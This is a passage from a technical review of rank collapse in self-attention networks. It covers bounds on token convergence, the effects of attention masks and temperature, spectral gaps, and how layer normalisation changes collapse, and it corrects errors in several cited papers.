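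√(maxᵢ δᵢ · Σᵢ δᵢ) ≤ γ maxⱼ,ⱼ′ Σᵢ |Eᵢⱼ − Eᵢⱼ′|.

A value of √N always works, because the maximum on the right is at least the largest δᵢ, and the sum of the δᵢ is at most N times the largest one.

The last step applies the one-layer bound repeatedly. If s is the size of the starting deviation and c is the constant in front of the cube, the bounds after one, two and three layers are cs³, c⁴s⁹ and c¹³s²⁷.

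### The theorems and their conditions

For a network of L self-attention layers with H heads each, the bound is

‖R_L‖₁,∞ ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) s^(3^L), with c = 4γβH/√d_QK.

Setting H = 1 gives the single-head theorem. Both versions need the following conditions:

- The network has no skip connections and no feed-forward layers, and every token can attend to every other.
- With one head, β is at least ‖W_QK‖₁‖W_V‖₁,∞ in every layer. With several heads, the product W_V W_O replaces W_V, where W_O is the part of the output matrix that belongs to the head, and the condition applies to every head.
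- In every layer and head, the entries within a row of E differ by at most 1.256.
- The same γ works for every layer and head.

With several heads, the proof sums their contributions separately in the column norm and the row norm, because the composite measure violates the triangle inequality. Strictly, β must then account for the largest column norm and the largest row norm across heads, even when these come from different heads.

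Dong and colleagues write that the bound guarantees convergence for inputs with a small deviation whenever c is below 1. How small the deviation must be becomes clear when the bound is rewritten as

c^(−1/2) (c^(1/2) s)^(3^L).

The bound falls to zero exactly when √c · s is below 1, where s is the starting deviation. With c = 0.25 and s = 1, this product is 0.5, and the bound is 0.25 after one layer, 0.0039 after two and 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ after three. With the same c and s = 3, the product is 1.5, and the bound rises to 6.75 and then to 77. The bound can still fall to zero when c exceeds 1, if s is small enough. With c = 4 and s = 0.4, it falls to 0.26, 0.067 and 0.0012.

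Tokens can move apart, although a growing upper bound alone doesn't show this. In the example with tokens (1, a) and (1, −a), let the value matrix double the second entry, so that a′ = 2a tanh(a²). Then a = 0.741 stays the same from layer to layer, while five layers reduce a = 0.7 to 0.00003 and increase a = 0.8 to 8.8. Attention alone can therefore keep tokens apart if the scores and value weights are large enough, so guaranteeing collapse requires some condition on the starting deviation.

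For realistic inputs, however, the theorem's condition is extremely strict. If 128 tokens of 768 entries have deviations that follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, a typical entry has an absolute value of about 0.8, so column sums are about 102, row sums are about 614, and s is at least about 250. The bound then converges only if c is below 0.000016. With 12 heads, keys of 64 entries and γ = 1, β would have to be below 0.000003, so either the scores or the layer's output would be almost zero. Dong and colleagues call their estimate "rather pessimistic" because their experiments showed collapse far outside the guaranteed range. The theorem explains why collapse accelerates once tokens are close, but it does little to explain how tokens in ordinary networks get that close.

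The theorem bounds absolute deviation, so it also covers cases where the whole matrix shrinks. If the tokens in the example have only their second entry, a and −a, both go to zero under the same formula but stay opposite, so the relative measure stays constant. The relative measure falls too when a shared component survives the value matrices, as the first entry does in the original example.

### Corrections and related bounds

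The first version of the theorem omitted γ and the limit of 1.256. Its proof used the largest δᵢ where the column norm requires the sum over all tokens. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* pointed out hidden assumptions in the proof and gave a counterexample to this step. The revised text of Dong and colleagues includes both γ and the limit. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* rederived the result in 2025 and filled further gaps.

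The revised proof still multiplies an inequality between weights by R, whose entries can be negative, so the inequality may no longer hold. Taking absolute values first fixes this step and leaves the final bound unchanged. The proof also measures how far the tokens deviate from a single shared row, chosen to make that deviation as small as possible. Using the mean token as the shared row at most doubles the measured deviation, because subtracting the mean less than doubles either norm.

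Arangath Joseph and colleagues restate the theorem with γ and add a version in the Frobenius norm. In their formula the starting deviation has exponent 3 at every depth, whereas repeated cubing gives 3^L. Their derivation also assumes that the Frobenius norm is never smaller than the largest column sum, which is false for a column of ones. The inequalities between the two measures given earlier lead to a correct version:

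μ(X_L) ≤ √min(N, d) · c^(−1/2) (c^(1/2) (Nd)^¼ μ(X₀))^(3^L).

The rate is still doubly exponential, but the condition on the starting deviation is stricter.

A different kind of bound avoids the need for a small starting deviation. *Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* shows that if no score exceeds α in absolute value, one layer satisfies

μ(X′) ≤ √(N e^(2α) / (e^(2α) + N − 1)) · ‖W_V‖₂ · μ(X),

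where ‖W_V‖₂ is the largest singular value of W_V. This bound is linear in the deviation, and the square root is never below 1, so it guarantees shrinkage only if the value weights are small. For 128 tokens with scores up to 1, the root is 2.65 and ‖W_V‖₂ must be below 0.38. Value weights that small shrink the mean token as well, so the relative measure need not fall.

The cubic rate is not specific to softmax. Lapenna, Fioresi and Gharesifard (2026), in *Sinkhorn doubly stochastic attention rank decay analysis*, studied attention whose rows and columns both sum to one. They obtained it with the Sinkhorn algorithm, which rescales rows and columns in turn until both conditions hold. When the scores are small, the resulting matrix is close to 1/N in every entry plus a correction proportional to the scores. The same argument then gives

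‖R′‖₂ ≤ (λβ/√(N d_QK)) ‖R‖₂³,

where λ is a constant between 0 and 1 and β bounds the product of the weight norms. As Lapenna and colleagues explain, the cube arises because the layer computes the mixing matrix from X and then applies it to X, whereas the classical results concern independent matrices.

In transformers trained on a dataset of news articles, the product of the attention matrices, measured layer by layer, lost rank considerably later with Sinkhorn attention than with softmax. Two kinds of attention can therefore share a doubly exponential bound and still collapse at very different depths.

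*On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* modifies attention so that each layer inherits part of its attention scores from the previous layer through a hidden state. The scores then no longer depend only on the current tokens, and the upper bound on the deviation decays exponentially rather than doubly exponentially. Setting the inherited part to zero restores the doubly exponential bound. This fits the explanation above, although a looser upper bound doesn't by itself prove slower collapse.

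### Several heads as a sum of paths

With several heads, a layer adds up their outputs. Write M(l, h) for the mixing matrix of head h in layer l, and W(l, h) for its value and output matrices multiplied together. Two layers give

X₂ = Σ_h Σ_g M(2, h) M(1, g) X W(1, g) W(2, h).

With two heads per layer this sum has four terms, one for each choice of a head in layer 1 and a head in layer 2. Continuing through L layers gives one term for each sequence of heads:

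X_L = Σ M(L, h_L) ⋯ M(1, h₁) X W(1, h₁) ⋯ W(L, h_L).

Dong and colleagues call each sequence of heads, one from each layer, a path. A network with L layers of H heads has H^L paths, or about 8.9 trillion for 12 layers of 12 heads. (With skip connections, paths can also bypass layers.) Each path multiplies the input matrix X on the left by a single row-stochastic matrix, as a one-head network does. Biases add the same vector to every token, because a row-stochastic matrix leaves identical rows unchanged.

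The paths depend on one another, however, because head h in layer 2 computes its scores from X₁, which contains the output of every head in layer 1. The single-head theorem therefore doesn't apply to an individual path, and the proof of the multi-head theorem bounds the whole layer instead.

It is still possible to show that each path collapses under the conditions of the multi-head theorem. Write each mixing matrix on the path as M_l = 1q_l + F_l, where F_l is its difference from a matrix with identical rows. The rows of M_l and 1q_l both sum to one, so the rows of F_l sum to zero and F_l1 = 0. For two layers,

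M₂M₁R = 1(q₂M₁R) + F₂1q₁R + F₂F₁R = 1(q₂M₁R) + F₂F₁R.

Only the term F₂F₁R can differ between tokens, and with L layers this term becomes F_L ⋯ F₁R. Each F_l is proportional to the square of the deviation entering layer l. If those deviations scale as s, s³, s⁹ and so on, the factors scale as s², s⁶, s¹⁸. Multiplying them by R, which scales as s, gives s⁹ after two layers and s²⁷ after three, the same powers as in the theorem.

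Adding heads creates more paths but cannot stop the collapse when √c · s is below 1. The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, while each path's deviation shrinks doubly exponentially. At √c · s = 0.5 and 12 layers, the last factor in the bound is about 10^(−160,000), too small for even trillions of paths to offset.

### Removing skip connections from trained models

Dong and colleagues tested the prediction in 2021 on three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet. They ran 32 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies through each model, before and after training, and measured the relative deviation at every layer. When they removed the skip connections, the tokens converged rapidly in all three models. Keeping the feed-forward layers did not noticeably slow the convergence.

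The comparison isolates the effect of the skip connections because the weights and the input text stay the same. It shows that the attention weights of these trained models do not keep tokens distinct on their own, and that collapse also occurs with weights larger than the tiny ones for which the theorem guarantees it.

Removing skip connections from a trained model doesn't show how a model trained without them would behave. In an ordinary transformer, each layer learns an update that the skip connection adds to the existing tokens. Without that connection, the update replaces the tokens, and every layer after the first receives inputs unlike those it was trained on. Dong and colleagues warn of this for the feed-forward layers, and expect slower convergence if the network is retrained. The attention layers face the same change, and training without skip connections might give them larger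 attention scores or value weights that preserve differences between tokens. The curves for untrained models don't have this problem, because their weights had not adapted to skip connections, but they apply only to random initial weights.

*Force without transmission* collapsed small transformers by weakening their skip connections, then trained copies of them further so the weights could adapt. It describes the existing theory of rank collapse as a theory of networks at initialisation. The 2021 theorem does allow trained weights that meet its conditions, but it doesn't predict whether training will keep the weights within those conditions.

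### Two points on a circle

To study collapse in a successfully trained model, Dong and colleagues trained a single-layer transformer to follow two arcs of a circle with radius 0.3. One arc started at (−0.3, 0) and the other at (0.3, 0), and both ran counter-clockwise through 1,000 points. The model received a pair of opposite points and had to predict the next point on each arc. During training it always received the correct current points, and it learned to predict the next ones with almost no error.

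At test time, the model received its own predictions as input for the next step. Applying one layer repeatedly is equivalent to running a deep network with the same weights in every layer, so the theory predicts that the two points will merge. Training never passed through this deep network, so the experiment separates collapse from the difficulty of optimising deep networks without skip connections.

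With attention alone, the two paths left the circle and converged. The effect was clear at a hidden width of 32 and faded with width until it was barely visible at 128. Adding a feed-forward layer or a skip connection stopped or drastically slowed the convergence, although the skip connection also tended to hold the points in place. Dong and colleagues attribute the effect of width to larger initial weights, which increase β and loosen the bound.

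The earlier two-token formula suggests a more direct reason. For opposite points at distance a from the centre, a simple one-head layer produces points at distance w·a·tanh(ka²), where w is the strength of the value weights and k that of the scores. Perfect predictions require w·tanh(ka²) = 1 at a = 0.3. But this balance is unstable. With u = 0.09k, each step multiplies a small error in the distance by

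1 + 4u/sinh(2u),

where sinh is the hyperbolic sine. The multiplier is 2.1 at u = 1 and 1.002 at u = 5. A model can therefore predict the next step almost perfectly and still drift inwards until the points merge, and stronger scores make the drift much slower. An outward error would push the points apart instead.

The trained models had between 32 and 128 hidden dimensions, so this calculation is only a simplified picture of them. The experiment uses two tokens and reports plotted paths without measured rates. Changing the width also affects other things besides β, including how accurately a model can fit each step, so comparing widths doesn't isolate the quantity in the theorem.

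## How attention masks and sharper attention change the rate of collapse

Dong and colleagues' theorem assumes that every token can attend to every other. Its proof relies on the rows of the mixing matrix M becoming equal as the tokens become alike, which a mask prevents. Under a causal mask, the first token attends only to itself, so the first row of M is always (1, 0, 0, …), while every later row puts weight on at least two tokens.

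Under a causal mask, the second token attends only to itself, with weight w, and to the first token, with weight 1 − w. After one layer, the difference between the two tokens is w(x₂ − x₁), multiplied by the value matrix. As the tokens become alike, their scores even out and w approaches 1/2, so attention roughly halves the difference at each further layer. Full attention would reduce a small difference to roughly its cube. A causal network therefore collapses exponentially with depth rather than doubly exponentially, unless the value weights shrink the tokens very fast.

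### A mask as a directed graph

To cover masks in general, Wu and colleagues treat a mask as a directed graph whose nodes are the tokens. An edge runs from token j to token i if i may attend to j, so the edges follow the flow of information. A centre node is a token with a path to every other token. The radius r is the distance from a centre node to the token farthest from it, and if there are several centre nodes, the smallest such distance counts. (This r has nothing to do with the relative measure.)

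With full attention, every token is a centre node and the radius is 1. With a causal mask, only the first token is a centre node, but the radius is still 1 because every later token attends to it directly. A sliding window lets each token attend only to itself and its nearest neighbours, so information takes many layers to cross the sequence. For 128 tokens and a window of one neighbour on each side, every token is a centre node and the radius is 64. If the window contains only the token itself and the one before it, the first token is the only centre node and the radius is 127.

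The theorem states that if the graph has a centre node, then after t layers

μ(X_t) ≤ C(1 − ε^r)^(t/r),

where C does not depend on t, and ε is a positive number that no permitted attention weight falls below. It rests on these assumptions:

- The network consists of single-head attention layers, with no skip connections, normalisation or feed-forward layers.
- Every token may attend to itself.
- The query and key matrices stay below a fixed size at every depth.
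- The product of the value matrices also stays below a fixed size, however many layers it covers.

The two size limits keep the scores within a fixed range, which guarantees that a suitable ε exists. They rule out the earlier example, in which attention weights of 4⁻ˡ shrank with depth and the tokens never converged to the same vector.

The proof can apply the splitting from the earlier argument for full attention to the product of r consecutive mixing matrices. A path of at most r edges leads from the centre node to each token, and since every token attends to itself, a shorter path can be extended to exactly r steps with self-loops. Each step has weight at least ε, so the product gives every token a weight of at least ε^r on the centre node. In each column of the token matrix, the gap between the largest and smallest entries therefore shrinks to at most 1 − ε^r times its previous size every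 r layers. One inequality in Wu and colleagues' proof is wrong as printed, but this argument gives the same rate.

### From a bound to a rate

The bound becomes weaker as the radius grows. But the theorem only limits how slow collapse can be, so a weaker bound for one mask than for another doesn't show that the network with the first mask collapses more slowly. Wu and colleagues infer from the weaker bound that collapse should be slower under local attention, and their abstract makes the stronger claim that sparse or local attention "provably" slows collapse. Lee and *Linear Algebra Foundations of Efficient Attention* (2026) both repeat the word "provably".

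When attention is uniform, meaning each token spreads its weight equally over the tokens it may attend to, the bound can be far from the actual rate of collapse. The table gives the factor by which differences between 128 tokens shrink per layer when the value matrices are identity matrices.

| Mask | Radius | ε | Factor allowed by the bound | Actual factor in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
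| Full | 1 | 1/128 | 0.992 | 0 |
| Causal | 1 | 1/128 | 0.992 | 0.5 |
| Window, one neighbour on each side | 64 | 1/3 | 1 − 5 × 10⁻³³ | 0.9998 |
| Window, previous token only | 127 | 1/2 | 1 − 5 × 10⁻⁴¹ | 0.5, after a delay of about 250 layers |

Uniform full attention makes all tokens identical in one layer, but the bound guarantees only a factor of 1 − 1/128 per layer. The bound is the same for full and causal attention, although their actual factors differ. It is loose for full attention mostly because it counts only one centre node. The earlier bound of 1 − Nε counts all N centre nodes and gives exactly 0 for uniform full attention.

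The bound becomes extremely weak when attention is less even. With full attention over 128 tokens and scores between −10 and 10, ε is guaranteed only to be at least about 1.6 × 10⁻¹¹.

In this table, local attention collapses more slowly than full attention, but that ranking depends on the attention weights. If each token under full attention puts 0.9999 of its weight on itself and spreads the rest evenly, differences between tokens shrink by 0.01% per layer, half as fast as under the uniform two-sided window.

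Local attention limits how far information can travel per layer, whatever the attention weights. Suppose the first 64 tokens of a 128-token sequence all equal a vector a, and the last 64 all equal b. If each token attends only to itself and one neighbour on each side, information moves at most one position per layer. After 12 layers, tokens 1 to 52 have therefore averaged only copies of a, and tokens 77 to 128 only copies of b. If the value matrices leave vectors unchanged, these 104 tokens still have their original values.

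The drawback of that protection is that those 104 tokens have also received no information from the other half of the sequence. Wu and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Earlier work had shown that transformers can approximate any sequence-to-sequence function if their mask gives every token a path to every other. These transformers need at least as many layers as the longest distance between two tokens, so a mask that mixes tokens quickly needs fewer layers but is more prone to collapse.

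*RankFormer* (2026), a paper on transformers for time series, points out that a causal mixing matrix is always invertible, because it is lower triangular and has only positive entries on its diagonal. A causal mixing step therefore never lowers the exact rank of the token matrix, while full attention can. This gives little protection against collapse in practice. For uniform causal attention over 128 tokens, the determinant is 1/128!, or about 10⁻²¹⁶, and the tokens still converge.

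### Measured effects of masks and temperature

Wu and colleagues compared the four masks on 3,000 excerpts of 128 tokens from Wikipedia. They stripped BERT down to its attention layers and ran it with both pretrained and random weights. Under every mask μ fell towards zero exponentially, but it fell more slowly when the mask was more local. A 128-layer network with random weights showed the same trend. These measurements, rather than the theorem, are the main evidence that local attention slows collapse in networks with realistic weights.

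The curves show absolute μ, so part of the fall may come from value weights that shrink the tokens. Those weights are the same under every mask, so the differences between masks must come from how attention mixes the tokens. The pretrained weights were trained with skip connections, as in the experiment of Dong and colleagues, and here also with full attention.

Making attention sharper also changes the mixing, because each token concentrates its weight on fewer others. The divisor √d_QK in the attention scores acts as a temperature, so a smaller divisor spreads the scores further apart. In the same attention-only networks, Wu and colleagues found that a smaller d_QK slowed the initial collapse under every mask. The effect was larger with global attention than with sparse masks, and larger in early layers than in late ones.

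Both patterns fit the mechanism of collapse. When a token can attend to only two or three others, sharper attention helps little. In later layers the tokens are already similar, so their attention scores barely differ, and dividing the scores by a smaller number still leaves them close together.

Wu and colleagues also note that sharper attention lowers ε, which weakens the theorem's bound. As with the radius, a weaker bound does not imply slower collapse. If two tokens both put 0.99 of their weight on the first token and 0.01 on the second, ε is 0.01 and the bound allows a factor of 0.99, yet one layer makes them identical. Sharp attention keeps tokens apart only if different tokens attend to different positions.

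Attention sinks are tokens, usually the first in the sequence, that receive a large share of attention whatever their meaning. Lee reviews work suggesting that sinks slow down mixing in large language models, and reports that sink tokens tend to have small value vectors. This makes sense in a model with skip connections, because a token that puts most of its attention on a small value vector receives only a small update. Without skip connections, sinks speed up mixing instead. If every token puts at least 0.8 of its attention weight on the same sink, one layer shrinks the gaps between tokens to at most 0.2 of their size.

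### A phase transition in untrained networks

In an untrained network, sharpness depends on the size of the initial query and key weights. Giorlandino and Goldt calculated its effect for very wide token vectors and very long sequences. With random weights, the scores approximately follow a normal distribution with mean zero. Giorlandino and Goldt let their standard deviation grow with the number of tokens N,

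σ = β√(log N),

and ask what happens at different values of β, the scale of the initial weights.

The softmax divides each exponential by the sum of all N of them. If the scores are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance σ² = β² log N, the expected sum comes mostly from scores near σ². The largest of the N scores is near σ√(2 log N), or √2 β log N. Both values are proportional to log N, so β determines which is larger. When β is below √2, many tokens have scores near σ², and each receives a vanishing share of the attention as N grows. When β is above √2, the sequence contains no scores that high, and the few largest scores dominate the sum.

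The threshold of √2 applies to perpendicular tokens of standard length. When tokens share a common part, the softmax cancels its effect on the scores, and only the remaining spread can sharpen attention. The critical value then rises to

β_c = √(2/(q(q − p))),

where q is the squared length of a token divided by d, and p is the dot product of two different tokens divided by d. If a normalisation holds q at 1, then p is the token alignment τ, and β_c = √(2/(1 − τ)).

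The same transition occurs in the random energy model from physics, in which a system occupies each of its many states with a probability proportional to the exponential of a random number. The system moves among a huge number of states at high temperature but stays in a few at low temperature. Giorlandino and Goldt used the model's solution and extended it to correlated scores with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that usually gives correct answers but isn't rigorous.

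To find the effect on the tokens, they use the inverse participation ratio Y, the sum of the squared weights in a row of M. It equals 1/N when attention is uniform and 1 when a single token receives all of it, so 1/Y is roughly the number of tokens that matter. In the limit of long sequences,

Y = 0 for β < β_c, and Y = 1 − β_c/β for β > β_c.

Suppose that all tokens have length 1 and every pair has cosine τ. A weighted average of them has squared length Y + τ(1 − Y), or (1 − τ)Y + τ. Two such averages have a dot product of about τ, provided that their weights concentrate on different tokens or spread over very many. The alignment after one layer is therefore

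τ′ = τ/((1 − τ)Y + τ).

When β is below β_c, Y is zero and τ′ is 1 for any positive τ, so a single layer aligns all the tokens. Above β_c, some differences survive. Giorlandino and Goldt conclude that large weights preserve diversity among the tokens, but applying their formula repeatedly shows that this diversity is eventually lost. With β = 3, tokens of fixed length and a starting alignment of 0.10, the alignment after successive layers is 0.18, 0.32, 0.52, 0.77 and 0.99. Because β_c grows with τ, it rises from 1.5 to above 3 over these layers, and the next layer then completes the collapse. The formula also neglects the overlap between rows of M, which grows as the tokens align and would speed up the collapse.

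Above β_c, large weights also cause entropy collapse. At β = 1.8 with perpendicular tokens, Y is 0.21, which corresponds to attention spread over about five tokens, regardless of sequence length. Giorlandino and Goldt trained one-layer transformers to fill in masked words in short stories. When the initial weights were small, the attention patterns became more diverse during training and the model learned. When they were large, attention entropy quickly fell to near zero and the model trained poorly, although a smaller learning rate reduced the damage.

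Neither side of the threshold is therefore safe for a deep network without skip connections. Giorlandino and Goldt recommend starting below β_c and using skip connections strong enough to keep the tokens apart. Common practice already starts far below β_c. The default initial weights in their BERT experiments correspond to a β of about 0.02.

### Finite sequences and causal models

At realistic sequence lengths, the transition is gradual. Giorlandino and Goldt expect the limiting formula to be accurate up to about β_c/2. Between β_c/2 and β_c, the sum in the softmax still settles near its average, but its fluctuations no longer follow a normal distribution, and a few large scores begin to matter. A simulation with 1,024 tokens qualitatively matched the predicted diagram, deviating most near the threshold.

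By an informal argument, they estimate that Y is about N^(−1 + β²/β_c²) below the threshold. That exponent comes from the entropy of the attention weights, and a direct calculation gives a larger correction. If σ now denotes only the spread that the softmax does not cancel, the average of the exponentials is e^(σ²/2) and the average of their squares is e^(2σ²). Up to β_c/2, therefore,

Y ≈ N e^(2σ²)/(N e^(σ²/2))² = e^(σ²)/N = N^(−1 + 2β²/β_c²).

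At β_c/2, Y is 1/√N. For 1,024 tokens with an alignment of 0.1, Y is 0.03, and the update formula gives an alignment of 0.78 after one layer, instead of the infinite-length value of 1. For a million tokens, it gives 0.99. Finite length therefore slows the collapse considerably at moderate β, but it makes almost no difference at the default scale of 0.02.

In a long sequence under causal attention, the late tokens collapse onto one another while the early ones remain distinct, because an early token averages over only a few others. For example, if 1,000 token vectors have length 1 and pairwise cosines of 0.1, one layer of uniform causal attention gives tokens 500 and 1,000 a cosine of 0.996, but tokens 1 and 1,000 a cosine of only 0.32.

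Giorlandino and Goldt saw the same division in an untrained 50-layer causal transformer with sequences of about 200 tokens. Their theory closely predicted the alignment of the last 50 tokens but not the first 50. This is consistent with the theorem of Wu and colleagues, which fixes the sequence length and lets the depth grow without limit. Early tokens converge eventually, but a longer sequence doesn't make them converge faster. For example, the gap between the first two tokens shrinks by half in each layer, regardless of sequence length.

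### Long sequences and the spectral gap

A long sequence can thus cause collapse faster than depth alone would. *Mind the Gap* (Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner, 2024) calls this "collapse in width", where width is the number of tokens. The paper explains it through the eigenvalues of M in an untrained network whose score spread does not grow with N.

Such a matrix is the sum of a uniform part, with 1/N in every entry, and a random part with mean zero:

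M = 11ᵀ/N + M⊥.

The uniform part has one non-zero eigenvalue, which is 1 and belongs to the pattern in which all tokens are equal. The entries of the random part largely cancel, and its eigenvalues fill a disc whose radius shrinks as 1/√N. Nait Saada and colleagues prove that for perpendicular input tokens, the second-largest singular value of M approaches 2c/√N, where c is the standard deviation of the exponentiated scores divided by their mean. If the scores have a standard deviation of 1, c is about 1.3, and for 1,024 tokens the second singular value is about 0.08. Because of this distance between 1 and the rest, called the spectral gap, one layer preserves what the tokens have in common at full strength and reduces every other pattern to about 8% or less.

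They derive from the gap that one layer brings the stable rank down to 1 as N grows, and they describe this as the tokens converging to a single point. But their stable rank is that of XXᵀ, whose singular values are the squares of those of the token matrix X. Squaring suppresses many small singular values that together still matter. Two rows of M have a dot product of about 1/N and squared lengths of about (1 + c²)/N, so perpendicular tokens have an alignment of about 1/(1 + c²) after one layer, or e^(−σ²) for normally distributed scores. This is 0.99 when σ = 0.1 but only 0.37 when σ = 1, where the stable rank of X itself approaches 2.7, not 1.

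One layer therefore aligns perpendicular tokens almost completely only when the scores are small. When the scores are larger, the first layer aligns the tokens partly, and a second layer aligns them almost completely if the sequence is long, because averaging keeps what the tokens have in common and removes their differences.

The proof assumes that the token vectors are perpendicular, which is possible only if there are no more tokens than entries in each vector. To test whether the gap depends on this assumption, Nait Saada and colleagues fed ordinary text to untrained encoders of the BERT family. The gap persisted even though the token vectors were not perpendicular. It also persisted in TinyBERT, which has 312 entries per token vector, on sequences of more than 312 tokens. All of these networks had random weights, so the results apply to the start of training.

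In another test they replaced M with the identity matrix, which mixes nothing, and the stable rank still fell with depth. They take this as evidence that collapse in depth is inevitable, but without mixing, nothing makes different tokens become equal. The rank falls because a product of many random value matrices stretches one direction far more than the others. The tokens end up parallel or opposite to one another, which also gives a rank-one matrix.

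The spectral gap also suggests remedies. Nait Saada and colleagues remove the uniform part from M, which is one of the designs for deep models without skip connections. Giorlandino and Goldt point out that if the spread of the scores grows as √(log N), the disc of small eigenvalues does not shrink at the usual rate.

### How much sharper attention must become

Trained models face a related problem when their context becomes longer, since a fixed advantage in score counts for less against more competitors. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Attention Scaling in Long-Context Transformers*, studied a model without random weights in which the score of one token for another is b times their cosine. If all pairs have cosine τ, a token's own exponential is e^b and each of the other N − 1 is e^(τb). The two sides balance when

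b = log N/(1 − τ).

For τ = 0.5, the critical value of b is 13.8 for a thousand tokens and 27.6 for a million. If b grows like log N but with a smaller coefficient than the critical value has, one layer without a skip connection brings the alignment to 1 in the limit of long sequences. With a larger coefficient, M approaches the identity and the layer leaves its input unchanged. At the critical value, the new alignment is 4τ/(1 + 3τ), or 0.8 in this example. Chen and colleagues prove that the critical scale remains of order log N when the cosines vary within a range.

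The critical scale is log N here and √(log N) in the theory of Giorlandino and Goldt, but in both cases the best score must exceed a typical one by an amount proportional to log N. In the model of Chen and colleagues, the advantage of a token's own score is proportional to b, so b must grow as log N. In Giorlandino and Goldt's theory, the scores are random, and the largest of N scores is about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the mean, so a standard deviation of order √(log N) is enough.

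Several long-context methods already multiply the attention scores by a factor that grows with the sequence length N. Chen and colleagues list a factor proportional to log N for the Qwen language models and for the methods SSMax and SWAN-GPT, and one proportional to (log N)² for YaRN, a method for extending the context of a trained model.

The scaling law depends on how the tokens are arranged. In *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers*, Bruno, Chen and colleagues (2026) considered a fixed query among keys scattered at random over a sphere in d dimensions. A longer sequence contains more keys very close to the query, and separating the closest from the next ones requires a scale of N^(2/(d − 1)). When d = 11, that is N^0.2. Bruno and colleagues attribute the different laws to differences in how scores compete.

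In their model, attention can also spread over many tokens without causing collapse. Below the critical scale, every individual weight goes to zero as N grows, but as long as the scale also grows with N, attention concentrates on keys near the query. The output then approaches the query's direction multiplied by the value matrix, so tokens with different queries keep different outputs. Convergence is slower in this regime. If the value matrix is the identity, each layer moves tokens slightly towards the regions where the context is densest.

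## What layer normalisation and feed-forward layers do

Layer normalisation and feed-forward layers cannot separate tokens that are already identical, but they change the vectors that the next attention layer averages. Dong and colleagues' 2021 conclusion that normalisation has no effect on rank collapse depends on an algebraic error. They also concluded that feed-forward layers slow the collapse, but the upper bound they relied on doesn't prove this.

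### A mix-up of rows and columns

Dong and colleagues wrote the normalisation of an attention layer's output Y = MXW_V as

LN(Y) = (Y − 1b)D⁻¹,

where b holds the mean of each column of Y, and D is a diagonal matrix of the columns' standard deviations. A diagonal matrix on the right can merge with the value matrix, which gives a network of the same form with W_V D⁻¹ in place of W_V. Since multiplication on the right cannot raise a matrix's rank, they inferred that normalisation does not mitigate collapse.

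But the rows of a token matrix are the tokens, and normalisation rescales each token by its own factor. As Wu and colleagues pointed out, the diagonal matrix therefore belongs on the left:

X′ = D M X W_V, with Dᵢᵢ = 1/‖(M X W_V)ᵢ‖.

The simple version of normalisation, without mean subtraction, scales each token's vector to length 1. The diagonal matrix D that applies this scaling sits between the mixing matrices of neighbouring layers and cannot be merged with W_V. If M is a mixing matrix, DM has non-negative entries, but its rows no longer sum to one, so the results on repeated averaging don't carry over directly.

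Dong and colleagues' formula is closer to batch normalisation, which rescales each feature across examples, than to layer normalisation. Taken literally, it would prevent tokens from becoming identical, because every column of its output has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which fixes μ at √(Nd). The merged weights W_V D⁻¹ also grow without limit as the tokens converge and eventually violate the theorem's condition on weight size.

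### Value matrices that preserve angles

Correcting the slip doesn't by itself show that normalisation helps. Wu and colleagues proved that tokens still converge to a single point on the unit sphere if every value matrix is orthogonal, meaning that it rotates or reflects all tokens together without changing their lengths or angles. With full attention and bounded query and key matrices,

μ(X_t) ≤ C(1 − Nε²)^(t/2),

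where ε is again a lower bound on the attention weights. The starting tokens must be linearly independent, which requires N ≤ d. Under a causal mask, ε² replaces Nε², and no two starting tokens may have a negative cosine. Wu and colleagues checked this second condition on a few excerpts in untrained networks, and it held in BERT and ALBERT.

The rate follows from the smallest cosine between any two tokens, φ. The dot product of two new averages is itself a weighted average of the old dot products. At least Nε² of the weight falls on products of a token with itself, which equal 1, and all the others are at least φ. Before rescaling, the new dot product is therefore at least Nε² + (1 − Nε²)φ. An average of unit vectors is never longer than 1, so rescaling can only increase a dot product that isn't negative. Therefore, once φ is at least zero,

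1 − φ′ ≤ (1 − Nε²)(1 − φ).

The exponent is t/2 rather than t because μ is proportional to the square root of 1 − τ when all tokens have length 1. For a mask of radius r, ε² becomes ε^(2r) and t/2 becomes t/(2r). Wu and colleagues keep the factor N whenever every token can eventually reach every other, but their proof justifies this only if every token can do so within r layers.

Normalisation can even speed up the collapse. In the earlier example with tokens (1, a) and (1, −a) and an identity value matrix, rescaling both tokens to length 1 before computing the scores changes the update from a′ = a tanh(a²) to

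a′ = a tanh(a²/(1 + a²)).

Starting from a = 1, a falls to 0.46, 0.08 and 0.0005 over three layers with normalisation, compared with 0.76, 0.40 and 0.06 without it. Rescaling shortens these tokens, which makes the scores smaller and the attention more even. For small a, the update is still approximately a³, so convergence remains doubly exponential.

Wu and colleagues describe their theorem as a generalised, discrete version of an earlier result by Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*. That work treats depth as continuous time, as if a transformer had infinitely many layers that each move the tokens slightly:

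dxᵢ/dt = Pᵢ(Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ V xⱼ).

Here V is the value matrix, and Pᵢ removes the component along xᵢ, which keeps the token at length 1. Geshkovski and colleagues proved that all tokens approach one point exponentially fast if V is the identity, the query and key matrices are fixed, the starting tokens are random, and N ≤ d.

If N ≤ d, random tokens are guaranteed to all lie in one half of the sphere. With N = 2d, this happens with probability exactly one half. Other mathematicians have proved that tokens converge from almost every starting position when d is at least 3 and the queries and keys are also set to the identity, but they did not prove a rate.

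The continuous model's small steps imply a skip connection, because each layer adds its output to the existing token, whereas Wu and colleagues' model has none. If V = −I, tokens in the continuous model repel one another, while in a stack without skip connections they still converge.

### A value matrix that keeps two tokens apart

Other value matrices can prevent the collapse. The example given by Wu and colleagues has two tokens with two entries each, a causal mask, and query and key matrices set to zero, so that

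M = [[1, 0], [½, ½]] and W_V = [[1, w], [0, 1]].

The first token attends only to itself, and the second averages the two. The value matrix then adds w times a token's first entry to its second entry. With normalisation, the first token approaches (0, 1) or (0, −1), depending on the sign of its first entry. Suppose it is already at (0, 1), where it stays. The second token (p, q) then becomes

(p, q + 1 + wp)/2,

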